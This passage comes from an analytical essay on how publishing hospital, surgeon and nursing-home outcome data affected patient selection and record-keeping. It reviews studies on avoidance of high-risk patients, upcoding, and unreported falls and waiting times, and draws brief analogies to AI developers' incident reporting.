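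The 15% reduction is an average of widely varying results. Campanella and colleagues estimate that 99% of the variation among the studies reflects real differences between them rather than chance, so publication may not have a single, consistent effect. They rate the evidence as low in quality.

The result also depends on what the researchers compared. Six of the ten pooled studies compared the same hospitals before and after publication, and their combined estimate was a 15% reduction. The other four compared places with and without publication over the same period, which removes any improvement that happened everywhere, and their combined estimate was a 9% reduction. With so few studies, the gap could be chance, but the pattern is the same across the whole review. The review classified 9 of the 14 before-and-after studies as positive, compared with 4 of the 12 that used other places as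 a control. One further study used both methods and was positive.

Some of the ten pooled studies are also poor tests of publication. The review counts Guru's study of Ontario as positive, even though deaths fell while the reports were confidential. Another study evaluated a programme that paid hospitals bonuses for good results.

Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, was much more selective. Its *Impact of public release of performance data* (2018), by David Metcalfe and co-authors, included only trials, before-and-after studies with a control group, and studies that measured outcomes repeatedly so that readers could see any earlier trend. Only 12 studies qualified, four of them randomised, and the reviewers thought they were too different to combine. They concluded that publication may make little or no difference to what patients choose or what providers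 do, but may slightly improve some patient outcomes. They had low certainty in all of these findings and called the evidence inadequate to guide policy directly.

The two reviews are compatible. Campanella and colleagues found that death rates were lower on average when hospitals published their results. Metcalfe and co-authors examined how confidently that difference can be credited to publication. A simple before-and-after study can help show whether death rates fell, but it hardly helps show whether publication was the cause, because surgery was improving anyway. Low certainty also doesn't mean that publication fails. A true reduction in deaths of a few per cent would fit both reviews, and it would save many lives across a country's hospitals.

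The 12 studies that Metcalfe and co-authors reviewed also provided no evidence about adverse effects, so the review is no reason to worry less about surgeons turning patients away.

Prang and colleagues sound more confident, and find "moderate" evidence that publication improves clinical outcomes. But they use that word whenever more than half of the studies are significantly positive, and here 10 of 19 were. Of the 16 studies of deaths, six were significantly positive, seven showed no effect and three were mixed. The evidence reaches "moderate" only when results for infections, falls and readmissions are included. Counting studies also gives a small survey as much weight as a national one, and three of the favourable studies of primary care seem to have come from a single trial in China. That trial reduced some kinds of prescribing, such as combinations of antibiotics, but injections and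 overall antibiotic prescriptions rose.

In their 2026 review of heart and chest surgery, Leivaditis and colleagues describe the improvements as "modest but meaningful". They did not formally assess the studies for bias or pool the results, so this is a reasonable judgement by specialists, not a new measurement. "Modest" seems right, because the larger estimates mostly come from studies with the weakest controls, while the stronger studies mostly find small effects or none.

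Even the better studies struggle to separate the effect of publishing results from the effect of measuring them, because places that start publishing results usually start collecting them properly at the same time. New York's hospitals received standardised, risk-adjusted comparisons of their death rates for the first time, and a hospital that learns its patients are dying twice as often as expected may act whether or not a newspaper prints the figure. If measurement caused most of any improvement, a regulator could get much of the benefit by collecting comparable results and sharing them privately with hospitals.

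## Whether surgeons and hospitals avoided risky patients

A surgeon can lower their published death rate by turning away a few patients whose risk is higher than the state's formula estimates. Suppose the statewide death rate for bypass surgery is 2%, and 200 people a year come to a surgeon for a bypass. For 190 of them, the formula correctly estimates a 2% chance of dying from the operation. For the other ten, it estimates 10%, but the surgeon can see that the true figure is 22%. Without the operation, each of those ten has a 32% chance of dying of heart disease.

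| | Surgeon operates on all 200 | Surgeon refuses the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths the formula predicts | 3.8 + 1.0 = 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Deaths after surgery | 3.8 + 2.2 = 6.0 | 3.8 |
| Published rate | 6.0 ÷ 4.8 × 2% = 2.5% | 3.8 ÷ 3.8 × 2% = 2.0% |
| Deaths among all 200 people | 6.0 | 3.8 + 3.2 = 7.0 |

The published rate falls by a fifth, although no patient gets better care and one more dies. If the formula had given the ten patients their true risk, the surgeon's rate would have been 2.0%, and refusing them would not have changed it. *A contemporary risk model for predicting 30-day mortality following percutaneous coronary intervention* makes the same point about cardiologists. It adds that EuroSCORE II, a formula for predicting deaths after heart surgery, performed poorly for emergency operations.

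A report card doesn't include the bottom row of the table, because it leaves out the people who never had the operation.

### Bypass surgery in New York and Pennsylvania

Dranove and colleagues did include such people. They used the Medicare records of almost 1.8 million elderly people who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1994, and compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania after the report cards appeared with the change in other states. They judged how ill people had been beforehand by the total hospitals had spent on them in the previous year.

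Between 1990 and 1994, this earlier spending fell by 7% among bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania and hardly changed among bypass patients elsewhere. Among all heart-attack patients, it rose by 8–9% both in those two states and elsewhere. The patients who had bypass surgery in New York and Pennsylvania were therefore getting healthier before their operations, even though elderly people with heart disease in those states were not getting healthier overall.

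The share of heart-attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%. All of the extra operations went to people who had not been in hospital during the year before their heart attack. Those who had been in hospital, whom the study treats as sicker, were no more likely than before to get a bypass and about 1.6 percentage points less likely to have an angioplasty, from a base of about 9%.

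The sicker group then did worse. Their readmissions with heart failure rose by about two percentage points and their repeat heart attacks by about 0.4 points. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points if we assume the New York report cards began to have an effect in 1993, but the increase was not statistically significant if we assume 1991. Healthier patients had slightly fewer readmissions with heart failure.

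Dranove and colleagues also repeated the analysis on bypass patients alone, as earlier researchers had done. In this group, the report cards appeared to lower the death rate within a year by about one percentage point. The programme looked like a failure only when the researchers also counted people who didn't have surgery.

The sickest patients did benefit in one way, because teaching hospitals in the two states began to treat sicker heart-attack patients. Supporters of publication would hope for this change if those hospitals are better at difficult cases.

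Only two states had report cards of this kind, so other changes in their hospitals in the early 1990s could distort the study's result. The main findings on health held up in a narrower comparison with Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, but the rise in hospital spending did not. Past spending is also a crude measure of illness, since a costly hip replacement can make a fairly healthy person look sick.

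Missing procedures alone also can't easily explain the harm. In the main comparison, the sicker group had about 1.6 fewer angioplasties per 100 people but about two more readmissions with heart failure. Even if every missing angioplasty had led to a readmission, some of the extra readmissions would remain unexplained. Dranove and colleagues suspect that hospitals became more cautious with sick patients in ways the records don't show, but the cause could also be unrelated to report cards. They also warn that their data cover at most the first four years, before weaker surgeons had much time to improve or stop doing the operation.

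### Heart attacks and shock

Doctors have an even stronger reason to avoid some emergency patients. *The Double-edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting* (Zimmet, 2016) puts the death rate for angioplasty, also called percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI), at about 0.6% for planned cases, nearly 5% for the type of heart attack that usually involves a completely blocked artery, and above 40% for patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can't pump enough blood to keep their other organs working. One patient in shock therefore adds more expected deaths to a cardiologist's record than 60 planned cases.

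Moscucci, Eagle and colleagues (2005), in *Public reporting and case selection for percutaneous coronary interventions*, compared 69,048 PCI patients in New York, which published results, with 11,374 at eight hospitals in Michigan, which did not. In Michigan, 2.56% of the patients were in shock and 14.4% had had a heart attack, compared with 0.38% and 8.7% in New York. Because New York's patients were less ill, its lower death rate disappeared once the researchers adjusted for illness.

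A doctor interviewed by HealthDay did not believe that New York's cardiologists were avoiding patients, and thought the two states were hard to compare. Shock patients could also be a smaller share of New York's total because its cardiologists did far more planned procedures, even if nobody turned shock patients away. But to explain the whole gap, New York would have needed almost seven times as many other procedures per shock patient as the other state, which seems unlikely.

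*Association of public reporting for percutaneous coronary intervention with utilization and outcomes* (Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2012) avoided this problem by starting with everyone on Medicare who went to hospital with a heart attack. It compared New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania with seven nearby states that didn't publish PCI results. The table shows the percentage of patients who had PCI in 2010.

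| Patients | States that published | States that did not |
|---|---|---|
| All heart attacks | 37.7 | 42.7 |
| Heart attacks that usually involve a completely blocked artery | 61.8 | 68.0 |
| Shock or cardiac arrest | 41.5 | 46.7 |

The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were. Yet heart-attack patients were no more likely to die in the states that published results.

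Other studies had different results for deaths. The American College of Cardiology's *Public Reporting and Outcomes in Acute MI* (2015) summarises a study of 84,121 heart-attack patients in New York, Massachusetts and six nearby states, which again found less PCI where results were public, but this time more deaths in hospital. Singh, Mendirichaga and colleagues (2019), in *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support*, studied pumps and other devices that support a failing heart. Doctors in New York and Massachusetts used them less often for patients in shock, and more of these patients died there than in the comparison states. But among patients whose shock followed a heart attack, death rates were almost identical. The gap in device use was widest among patients who had not had a heart attack, which published PCI results do not explain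 well.

Some patients may have been no worse off without PCI. In an editorial on Joynt's study, quoted by MDedge, Mauro Moscucci suggested that some procedures doctors consider appropriate might bring certain patients no added benefit. Moscucci also raised the possibility that hospitals in states with published results record illnesses more thoroughly. Their patients would then look sicker on paper, and adjusting death rates for illness could hide extra deaths.

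A modest harm would also be hard to detect. If PCI would have saved one in 20 of the patients who did not receive it, a gap of five procedures per 100 patients would lead to 2.5 extra deaths per 1,000 heart attacks. Ordinary differences between states could easily hide an increase that small.

### What doctors said they did

Surveys suggest much more avoidance of risky patients than the hospital records do. In Pennsylvania, 63% of heart surgeons said that the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients. In another survey, two-thirds of New York surgeons said they had refused at least one high-risk patient in the previous year, mainly because of public reporting. Almost two-thirds of the PCI specialists who answered a survey in New York and Massachusetts had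 avoided the procedure at least twice because they worried about their published results, according to *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019).

Given these answers, the effect on the average patient could be small. Suppose 100 surgeons each see 150 bypass candidates a year, and 67 of the surgeons each refuse one to protect their figures. They refuse less than half a percent of the 15,000 candidates. But if 300 of the candidates are gravely ill and all 67 refusals are among them, surgeons turn away more than a fifth of the gravely ill. Some of those patients would find another surgeon, but a survey of doctors can't show how many.

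Surveys also attract people with strong views, and surgeons who dislike publication have a reason to emphasise its harms. *UK Trainee Cardiothoracic Surgeons' Perceptions of Public Outcome Reporting in Surgery* (Ganeshan and Baburi, 2021) reports a survey sent to all 257 trainees in the country, of whom 44 replied. Of those, 93% thought that publishing surgeons' patient death rates had made the specialty avoid risk. They were mostly describing their seniors' decisions.

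Interviews with ten of the trainees help explain how avoidance can spread. One said that surgeons don't want to be the only person in their unit accepting high-risk cases, because colleagues may see it as overconfidence. Another said that group meetings about difficult patients don't always help, because the surgeon can present the case in a way that gets the decision they want. But two trainees saw a benefit, since fear of a bad result had stopped some less experienced surgeons from making reckless decisions. A patient whom such a surgeon turns away may be better off if a more experienced surgeon accepts the case.

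### Evidence that surgeons kept operating

The best evidence against widespread avoidance comes from Britain. *Has the publication of cardiac surgery outcome data been associated with changes* (Bridgewater, Grayson and colleagues, 2007) examined 25,730 bypass patients at the four public heart-surgery centres in north-west England between 1997 and 2005. It compared the four years before April 2001 with the four years after, because British hospitals' results became public that year.

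The number of high-risk patients who had surgery rose from 449 a year to 547, and their share of all patients rose from 14.1% to 16.8%. The number at very high risk rose only slightly, from 41 a year to 47. Over the whole period, the death rate fell from 2.4% to 1.8%, even though the formula predicted an increase.

If publication had frightened surgeons as much as the surveys suggest, these numbers should have fallen. In a television programme's survey in 2000, 90% of British heart surgeons thought colleagues were already avoiding high-risk cases in anticipation of publication. Many may have overestimated how often others did this.

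Bridgewater's study can't rule out avoidance, though. It has no records of people whom surgeons turned down, so refusals could have risen unnoticed if doctors were also referring more high-risk patients. Newspapers didn't publish named surgeons' results until 2005, after the study ended, but most surgeons had expected it for some time. Patients with a previous bypass operation or a very weak heart did become less common in the study. Better PCI may have removed the need for some of their operations, but surgeons may also have been declining them.

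British cardiologists also seem to have kept treating difficult cases after individual PCI results became public in 2012. Kelham and colleagues describe a study of more than 120,000 PCI patients in London between 2005 and 2015. Patients became older and sicker over time, and more were in shock or had survived a cardiac arrest. Deaths within 30 days had been rising, but publication was associated with a 35% fall. The study had no comparison city and followed only people who had PCI. Kelham and colleagues suggest that doctors in a public health service may feel less pressure from published figures than American doctors do, though they doubt many patients anywhere use the reports to choose a doctor.

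In *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling*, Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998) found no sign that elderly patients were leaving the state in large numbers for surgery, though critics suspected that the sickest patients were. The share of elderly New Yorkers who had their bypass in another state fell from 12.5% in 1987 to 11.3% in 1992, according to California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE*. This is good evidence that elderly patients did not lose access to surgery on a large scale, but weaker evidence about the sickest, because a few hundred of them could have left while a larger number of less sick patients stayed.

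Bridgewater and colleagues also cite a report that the number of high-risk bypass patients in New York rose by 73% in the first three years. This could be consistent with Dranove's finding that surgeons operated on a healthier group on average, if the number of healthy patients grew even faster. Some of the increase may also have come from hospitals recording more illnesses.

### When New York stopped counting shock patients

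In 2006, New York's health department began excluding patients in cardiogenic shock from its published PCI death rates because it worried that doctors were avoiding them. The exclusion started as a trial and became permanent in 2008. If doctors had been avoiding these patients for fear of the published figures, they should have treated more of them after the change.

James McCabe and co-authors tested this by comparing New York with California, Massachusetts, Michigan and New Jersey, using the records of 45,977 people who had a heart attack and went into shock between 2002 and 2012. Zimmet reports that in New York, the share who had PCI rose from 30.5% to 39.7%, and the share who died in hospital fell from 47.1% to 35.5%. After adjustment, patients were 28% more likely to have PCI than before in New York, and 9% more likely in the other states. Their risk of dying fell by 24% in New York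 and 9% in the other states, according to Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016).

The increase in treatment supports the idea that publication had discouraged doctors from performing PCI on shock patients, but PCI alone cannot explain all of the improvement in survival. If New York had only matched the other states' adjusted trends, roughly 6 fewer of every 100 shock patients would have had PCI and roughly 7 more would have died, so each extra procedure would have had to save more than one life to account for the difference. Other care may also have improved, or hospitals may have begun to diagnose shock in milder cases now that the diagnosis removed a patient from the published figures.

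There is some evidence that doctors adapted to the new rule. They increasingly gave shock patients a test that measures pressures inside the heart, which can help prove that a patient qualifies for exclusion, while its use fell among heart-attack patients in general.

Bangalore, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York*, cast doubt on the exclusion's effect on treatment too. They matched 1,063 shock patients in New York with 1,063 similar ones in Michigan. PCI rose from 31.1% to 40.7% in New York, almost exactly as McCabe had found, but it rose from 41.2% to 57.8% in Michigan, so the gap between the states widened. Comparisons with New Jersey and California gave similar results. McCabe's study is much larger, but if the exclusion had clearly worked, its effect should have appeared in both studies.

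New York tried again in 2010 by excluding from its public reports some patients who were in a coma after a cardiac arrest. *Management of Patients With Cardiac Arrest Complicating Myocardial Infarction in New York* (Strom, McCabe and Waldo, 2017) found no effect. Before the change, heart-attack patients with a cardiac arrest were 21% less likely to have PCI in New York than in the comparison states. Afterwards they were 18% less likely, a change that chance could easily explain, and deaths did not fall faster in New York than in the comparison states.

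Doctors may have remained cautious because they couldn't be sure which patients the state would exclude. Singh and colleagues point out that reviewers can decide after the procedure that a patient's shock wasn't severe enough to qualify, and the death then counts against the doctor. If an AI incident rule made allowances for unusually risky uses, developers would still avoid those uses unless they knew in advance that the allowances would apply.

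Another remedy is to publish results for everyone with an illness, whether or not they have a procedure. A hospital then can't improve its figures by withholding PCI from a heart-attack patient, because the patient's death counts either way. Dranove and colleagues looked at California and Wisconsin, which published death rates by illness in the early 1990s, and found no robust evidence of selection. But those reports used less detailed data than New York's, so doctors may not have taken them seriously enough to avoid risky patients.

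### How many patients, and which ones

Massachusetts gives the most useful estimate of the effect's size because Joynt and colleagues could compare the state before and after publication began. The table shows the percentage of patients who had PCI, not adjusted for illness.

| Patients | Massachusetts, before → after | States that did not publish, before → after | Change in Massachusetts relative to the others |
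|---|---|---|---|
| All heart attacks | 40.6 → 41.1 | 41.8 → 45.6 | −3.3 points |
| Shock or cardiac arrest | 44.2 → 43.9 | 36.6 → 44.8 | −8.5 points |

On these figures, about 3 in every 100 heart-attack patients missed a procedure they would otherwise have had, as did 8 or 9 in every 100 of those with shock or cardiac arrest. Both differences were statistically significant after adjustment. They arose because PCI became more common in the other states but not in Massachusetts, rather than because Massachusetts doctors started refusing patients they would once have treated. For shock and cardiac arrest, the other states started with much lower PCI rates than Massachusetts and ended with similar ones, so some of the 8.5-point difference may just reflect their catching up.

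The shift appears smaller for planned bypass surgery. Dranove and colleagues found that bypass patients' average prior hospital spending fell by about 4–5% in New York and Pennsylvania relative to other states, after adjusting for other differences. The British studies found no overall decline in risky cases. Bridgewater and colleagues cite research showing that report cards widened racial and ethnic disparities in bypass surgery, so the sickest patients may not have been the only ones who lost out.

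Strong evidence suggests that American doctors withheld some emergency PCI because of published results, particularly from patients in shock. Several studies with different designs support this, and many doctors admit to it. How many people died as a result is still unknown. Joynt and colleagues found no increase in deaths among heart-attack patients as a whole. Dranove's study found a rise in deaths among sicker patients, but it was statistically significant under only one of the study's two assumptions about when New York's report cards took effect. None of these studies followed individual patients whom a doctor had refused.

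## Whether hospitals and care homes altered the data

A hospital that has accepted a very sick patient can still improve its published figures by changing the record. It can list more illnesses, leave out a bad event or alter the time of an event. Some of these changes are fraud, but hospitals also fill in records that used to be incomplete, which can change the published figures just as much.

### How extra illnesses lower a death rate

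Suppose a hospital performs 500 bypass operations in a year, 15 of the patients die, and the statewide death rate is 3%. The state's formula estimates a 5% chance of death for a patient with chronic lung disease and 2% for everyone else. The table shows how the published rate changes if the hospital records lung disease in 150 of these patients instead of 50.

| | Lung disease recorded in 50 patients | Lung disease recorded in 150 patients |
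|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths, patients with lung disease | 50 × 5% = 2.5 | 150 × 5% = 7.5 |
| Expected deaths, other patients | 450 × 2% = 9.0 | 350 × 2% = 7.0 |
| Total expected deaths | 11.5 | 14.5 |
| Actual deaths | 15 | 15 |
| Published rate | 15 ÷ 11.5 × 3% = 3.9% | 15 ÷ 14.5 × 3% = 3.1% |

The rate falls by a fifth, although the patients, the surgeons and the deaths are the same. If 150 patients really have lung disease, 3.1% is the fairer figure, and careless records had been damaging the hospital's reputation. If only 50 have it, 3.1% is false. Nobody can tell from the rate alone which is true.

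Removing deaths from the record is even more effective. Suppose the hospital keeps its count of 50 but files three of the patients who died, none of whom had lung disease, under a different operation. It now has 12 deaths against about 11.4 expected, and its rate is again 3.1%, after altering three records instead of 100.

Exaggeration also hurts honest hospitals. If many hospitals record lung disease in healthy patients, the disease will look less dangerous the next time the state fits its formula to the records. A hospital whose patients really have it then gets less credit for treating them.

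### New York's patients looked sicker

New York hospitals recorded much more illness among bypass patients after the state began publishing death rates. Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld reported in 1995 that the recorded share of these patients with congestive heart failure rose from 1.7% to 7.6% between 1989 and 1991, and the share with chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% to 17.4%. They attributed 41% of the fall in the state's risk-adjusted death rate to increases like these.

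The state's own figures suggest a similar share. Between 1989 and 1992 the adjusted death rate fell by about twice as large a percentage as the actual rate, so the average patient's predicted risk of death must have risen by about 34%. Roughly half of the adjusted improvement therefore came from patients being recorded as sicker.

Some of them probably were sicker, since surgeons were learning to operate on older and frailer people. But a 34% rise in three years is very steep, and Medicare's spending records suggest the opposite. Dranove and colleagues found that elderly heart-attack patients who had a bypass in New York and Pennsylvania had lower hospital costs in the year before, which suggests they were getting healthier. Surgeons could not alter those spending records to improve their ratings. The comparison is rough, because it covers two states, slightly different years and only some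 of the patients.

Hospitals that reported extra illnesses were probably motivated by their reputation, because the state's heart-surgery registry was separate from the bills that determined their income. The extra illnesses may still have been real. Before 1989, nobody outside the hospital had much use for a note that a bypass patient also had bad lungs, so many hospitals may simply have started recording such conditions.

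A correct diagnosis can still mislead if a hospital records a condition that developed after surgery as one that existed before it. *Using Medicare claims data to assess provider quality for CABG surgery* examined 13,577 bypass patients at New York's 31 heart-surgery hospitals in 1991 and 1992. In the Medicare bills, hospitals had coded some complications of surgery as illnesses the patients already had. If a patient's kidneys fail after a badly performed operation, a hospital that codes the kidney failure as an earlier illness gets credit for accepting a difficult case.

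These errors had made the formula look better than it was. The formula was scored on how often it gave a patient who died a higher risk than a patient who survived. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. When the researchers removed the complications, the score dropped from 0.78 to between 0.71 and 0.73.

### Coding that changes without publication

Hospitals also record more illness when their income depends on it. American hospitals earn more for patients with more severe diagnoses. *Hospital Billing*, an article from the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH), describes a study in which changes in the patients could not explain about two-thirds of the growth in high-severity cases by 2019. That share is an upper limit on exaggeration, because some of it could be better record-keeping. Since hospitals have this incentive whether or not anyone publishes their results,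 a rise in recorded illness after publication begins is not enough to show that publication caused it.

In England, a national surveillance system alerts a hospital when its death rate for a condition is unexpectedly high. According to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, most hospitals appeared to change some of their patient data after an alert about heart attacks or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). The changes made the hospitals look slightly worse. They raised the ratio of actual to expected deaths by 1–5%, because they reduced expected deaths by more than actual ones. If the hospitals had been trying to explain away the deaths, the ratio should have fallen.

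Deaths at these hospitals fell sharply about nine months later. Recoding could not explain the drop, because unadjusted death rates fell too, and a hospital can't lower those by recording more illnesses for its patients. The national regulator also requires an audit of each English hospital's data every year, a check that New York's hospitals may have lacked in 1990.

Mistakes about which patients have a condition can distort its death rate much more than mistakes about their other illnesses. *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* compared hospitals' codes with a careful reading of patients' charts. For a typical risk factor, the codes identified only about half of the patients who had it. Yet when the researchers used the charts to identify sepsis patients and the codes only for risk factors, hospitals' adjusted death rates correlated closely with the true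 ones (0.91). When they used the codes to identify sepsis patients as well, the correlation fell to 0.09, which makes the rates almost useless for comparing hospitals.

As far as anyone knows, the hospitals in that study were careless rather than dishonest. A hospital that deliberately exaggerated risk factors could do more damage than random errors do, but an auditor with limited time should probably still check first which patients the hospital counted. *The impact of changes in coding on mortality reports* describes how new ways of coding sepsis in England changed the mix of patients with that diagnosis, and so changed hospitals' expected death rate.

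### Falls that nursing homes left out

The clearest evidence that organisations omit failures from a public record comes from American nursing homes. Homes must regularly assess each resident and send the results to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. CMS uses these assessments to calculate the share of each home's residents who have had a fall with a major injury, such as a broken hip, and publishes it on its Care Compare website.

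When a care home resident goes into hospital, the home must file an assessment that includes any fall that injured the resident. The hospital, which has no stake in the home's rating, separately bills Medicare for treating the injury. Researchers can therefore start with the hospital's bill and check whether the home reported the fall.

*Assessment of nursing home reporting of major injury falls for quality measurement* (Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry, 2020) compared hospital bills with nursing homes' own reports for 2011 to 2015. It found 150,828 falls in the bills, of which the homes had reported 57.5%, according to McKnight's, a trade publication for care homes. *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), by the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), repeated the comparison for the year to June 2023. It found that homes had left out 18,369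 of 42,236 falls, so the share reported had hardly changed after a decade of public ratings.

The homes with the lowest published fall rates had left out the largest share of their falls. Those with rates of 2% or less had failed to report almost two-thirds of the falls that the inspector general found, compared with about a third at homes with rates of 5% or more. One large five-star home in New York had reported 3 of its 13 serious falls, and its published rate was 1.3%, against a national average of 3.4%. A few omissions can greatly change a home's rate, because HHS OIG (2026) found that 69% of homes had no more than three such falls in the year.

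This pattern is partly arithmetic, because a home that omits falls for any reason, including carelessness, will have a lower published rate. *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, by Sanghavi and Zihan Chen, shows how large the effect is. The table compares homes that reported fewer than half of their long-stay residents' serious falls between 2011 and 2017 with homes that reported at least 80%.

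| | Homes that reported few falls | Homes that reported most falls |
|---|---|---|
| Share of serious falls reported | 33.0% | 94.3% |
| Hospital stays for serious falls, per 100 residents | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Published fall rate | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Average quality rating (out of 5 stars) | 3.69 | 3.52 |

Residents of the two groups went to hospital after falls about equally often, but a family reading the website would have thought the first group was much safer. Families of Black residents were more likely to be misled, because Black people made up 16% of residents in the first group and 8% in the second. But homes with more Black residents reported pressure ulcers (wounds that develop when someone lies in one position too long) more completely.

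### Did the homes do it on purpose?

The inspector general did not determine why homes left falls out. For-profit homes omitted 45% of the falls, non-profit homes 39% and government homes 33%, which fits the idea that homes with more to gain from a good rating hide more. But the gap is modest, and the rate was high even in government homes.

Homes also left out a larger share of falls among short-stay residents, where doing so helped them least. From 2011 to 2015, they reported 62.9% of serious falls among long-stay residents but only 47.2% among short-stay residents, even though the website did not publish a short-stay fall rate at the time. By 2023 it did, but only the long-stay rate counted towards a home's stars. Homes still left out 54% of short-stay falls and 27% of long-stay falls. If their main purpose had been to protect their ratings, we would expect them to have left out a larger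 share of long-stay falls than short-stay ones.

Homes also did not seem to hide problems consistently. Sanghavi and Chen found that in states where homes reported falls more fully on average, they tended to report pressure ulcers less fully. Poor record-keeping could explain much of the incomplete reporting. *The Resident Assessment Instrument-Minimum Data Set 2.0 quality indicators*, a systematic review, describes an older study in which nurses compared homes' assessments with the homes' own medical charts. The two agreed only 65% of the time on whether a resident had fallen in the previous 30 days.

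Publication may therefore have made homes slow to correct errors that made them look better, even if few set out to deceive. Money affected the falls figures at most indirectly, since CMS planned to link payments to the long-stay rate but had not yet done so. Homes did have a financial interest in their star ratings, which help attract residents.

The star ratings still had some value. When the inspector general used hospital bills to count falls, residents of homes with fewer stars and fewer nurses fell more often, according to *OIG Reports Examine Trends in Nursing Home Fall Incidents and Underreporting*, a summary by the American law firm AGG. The stars also depend on inspections and staffing, which homes can't simply self-report.

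### Changing when the clock starts

Waiting times are easier to alter than deaths, because someone has to decide when the wait began. In the early 2000s, England's health service told ambulance crews to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times to bring them under the limit. Some services recorded many arrivals just before eight minutes and very few just after, a pattern that real journey times would not produce.

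Ambulance services also decided which calls were life-threatening. The share of calls they put in this category ranged from under 10% to over 50%, far more variation than regional differences in health could explain. A service could meet the target by keeping slow responses out of the category. Some of the variation may have come from honest disagreement about what counts as an emergency, but altering a recorded time after the event is harder to excuse.

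Emergency departments had four hours to treat patients and either discharge or admit them. The clock started when the patient came through the door, so some hospitals left patients waiting in ambulances outside. The recorded times were accurate, but the practice kept ambulances from answering other calls. It changed care as well as data, as Campbell's law would predict.

Besides the pressure of publication, managers of the services with the worst star ratings could lose their jobs. The same combination produced the large fall in long waits described earlier, so nobody can tell how much publication or the threat of dismissal contributed to either the shorter waits or the cheating.

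American veterans' hospitals falsified waiting times, but publication of the figures did little to cause this. The Department of Veterans Affairs wanted patients to be seen within 14 days of the date they asked for, and managers' appraisals and bonuses depended partly on how well they met this target. If a veteran phoned on March 1 and asked for the first available appointment, which was on June 1, a clerk could record a wait of zero days instead of 92 by entering June 1 as the date the veteran wanted.

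In 2014, after staff in Phoenix, Arizona, had raised concerns, the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general checked the cases of 226 veterans there. The hospital had reported an average wait of 24 days for a first primary-care appointment, but the true average was 115. Another 1,700 veterans were waiting without appearing on the official list. In a national audit, 13% of scheduling staff said they had been told to enter a date other than the one the veteran had asked for. The secretary of veterans affairs resigned.

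Unlike most of New York's fuller coding, this was fraud, since the clerks knew what date the veteran had requested. It is also a warning for supporters of confidential reporting, because keeping a figure internal doesn't protect it from manipulation if people's pay depends on it.

### Deaths just after day 30

A death is hard to hide, but doctors have some influence over its timing. Many heart-surgery programmes count deaths within 30 days of the operation. In 2014, Bryan Maxwell and co-authors examined national records of patients in hospital after major heart surgery and found that the daily risk of death rose just after day 30. One explanation is that some teams continued life support until the death would no longer count, which could prolong the suffering of patients with no hope of recovery.

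The timing could have a more innocent explanation, since a month is a natural point for doctors and families to ask whether treatment is still worthwhile. The records don't show why anyone withdrew life support. They also came from the whole country, including states without report cards, so the study can't isolate the effect of publication.

Postponing a death past day 30 keeps it out of the count only if the programme ignores later deaths in the same hospital stay. Leivaditis and colleagues say programmes typically include these deaths, so a patient who dies on day 31 without leaving hospital still counts. To avoid this, the hospital would also have to move the patient elsewhere before the death, much as Cleveland's hospitals lowered their in-hospital death rates when patients died soon after discharge. A longer period, such as 90 days, would make postponing deaths harder, but more of the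 deaths counted would be unrelated to the surgery.

### Checking the record against something else

CMS has started a programme to compare what selected nursing homes report to it with their medical charts. The programme begins with the measures that affect payment, using data from October 2024 onwards. An audit will catch a fall that staff recorded in the chart but left out of the assessment sent to CMS, but not a fall that nobody recorded.

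Software could make such checks cheaper. In *Accuracy of Minimum Data Set Fall Assessments in Long-Term Care Residents*, Graham, Li and colleagues (2024) describe a program they wrote to search clinical notes for falls, using records from 114 care homes for American veterans. When they checked its results by hand for 200 patients, 99% of the falls it flagged were real. Like an auditor, it can only find falls that staff have written down.

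Hospital bills don't depend on the home's staff. Sanghavi told McKnight's that inspections are difficult and costly on a large scale, and that CMS should make better use of the bills it already has. HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* used the same kind of matching and found even worse reporting by companies that care for people in their own homes.

CMS has agreed to use hospital bills in calculating the fall rate. In July 2025 it reported that its expert panel had split evenly between two ways of doing this. In the first, CMS would use the bills only to correct the severity of falls that a home had already reported as minor, so a home could still improve its rate by not reporting a fall at all. In the second, CMS would also count falls that appear only in the bills, which would remove the incentive to leave out any fall that put a resident in hospital.

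Even the second version has gaps. Medicare's bills don't include falls that never led to a hospital stay, or stays that someone else paid for, so HHS OIG could not calculate what the published rates should have been. It also warned that it may have missed some falls because private Medicare plans often submit incomplete records. The new measure may also be years away. HHS OIG's page for the report still listed its recommendations as open, with the next update due in January 2027.

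How common manipulation is across health care remains uncertain. AHRQ's *Closing the Quality Gap* (2012), a review for the federal agency that studies health-care quality, found little research on the harms of public reporting and noted that most studies did not confirm them. But researchers can seldom detect an omission without a second record to compare, and the large studies that matched nursing homes' reports to hospital bills came after the review. An AI developer's customers may hold a similar second record, such as a log of files that an agent deleted, but no public agency routinely matches those logs to the developer's reports.

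## What AI developers do when test results are published

AI companies sometimes fix a fault after an outsider publishes it. The best-documented case concerns software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three such products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (sold as Face++), on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products almost never misjudged men with lighter skin, but they misjudged between 21% and 35% of women with darker skin.

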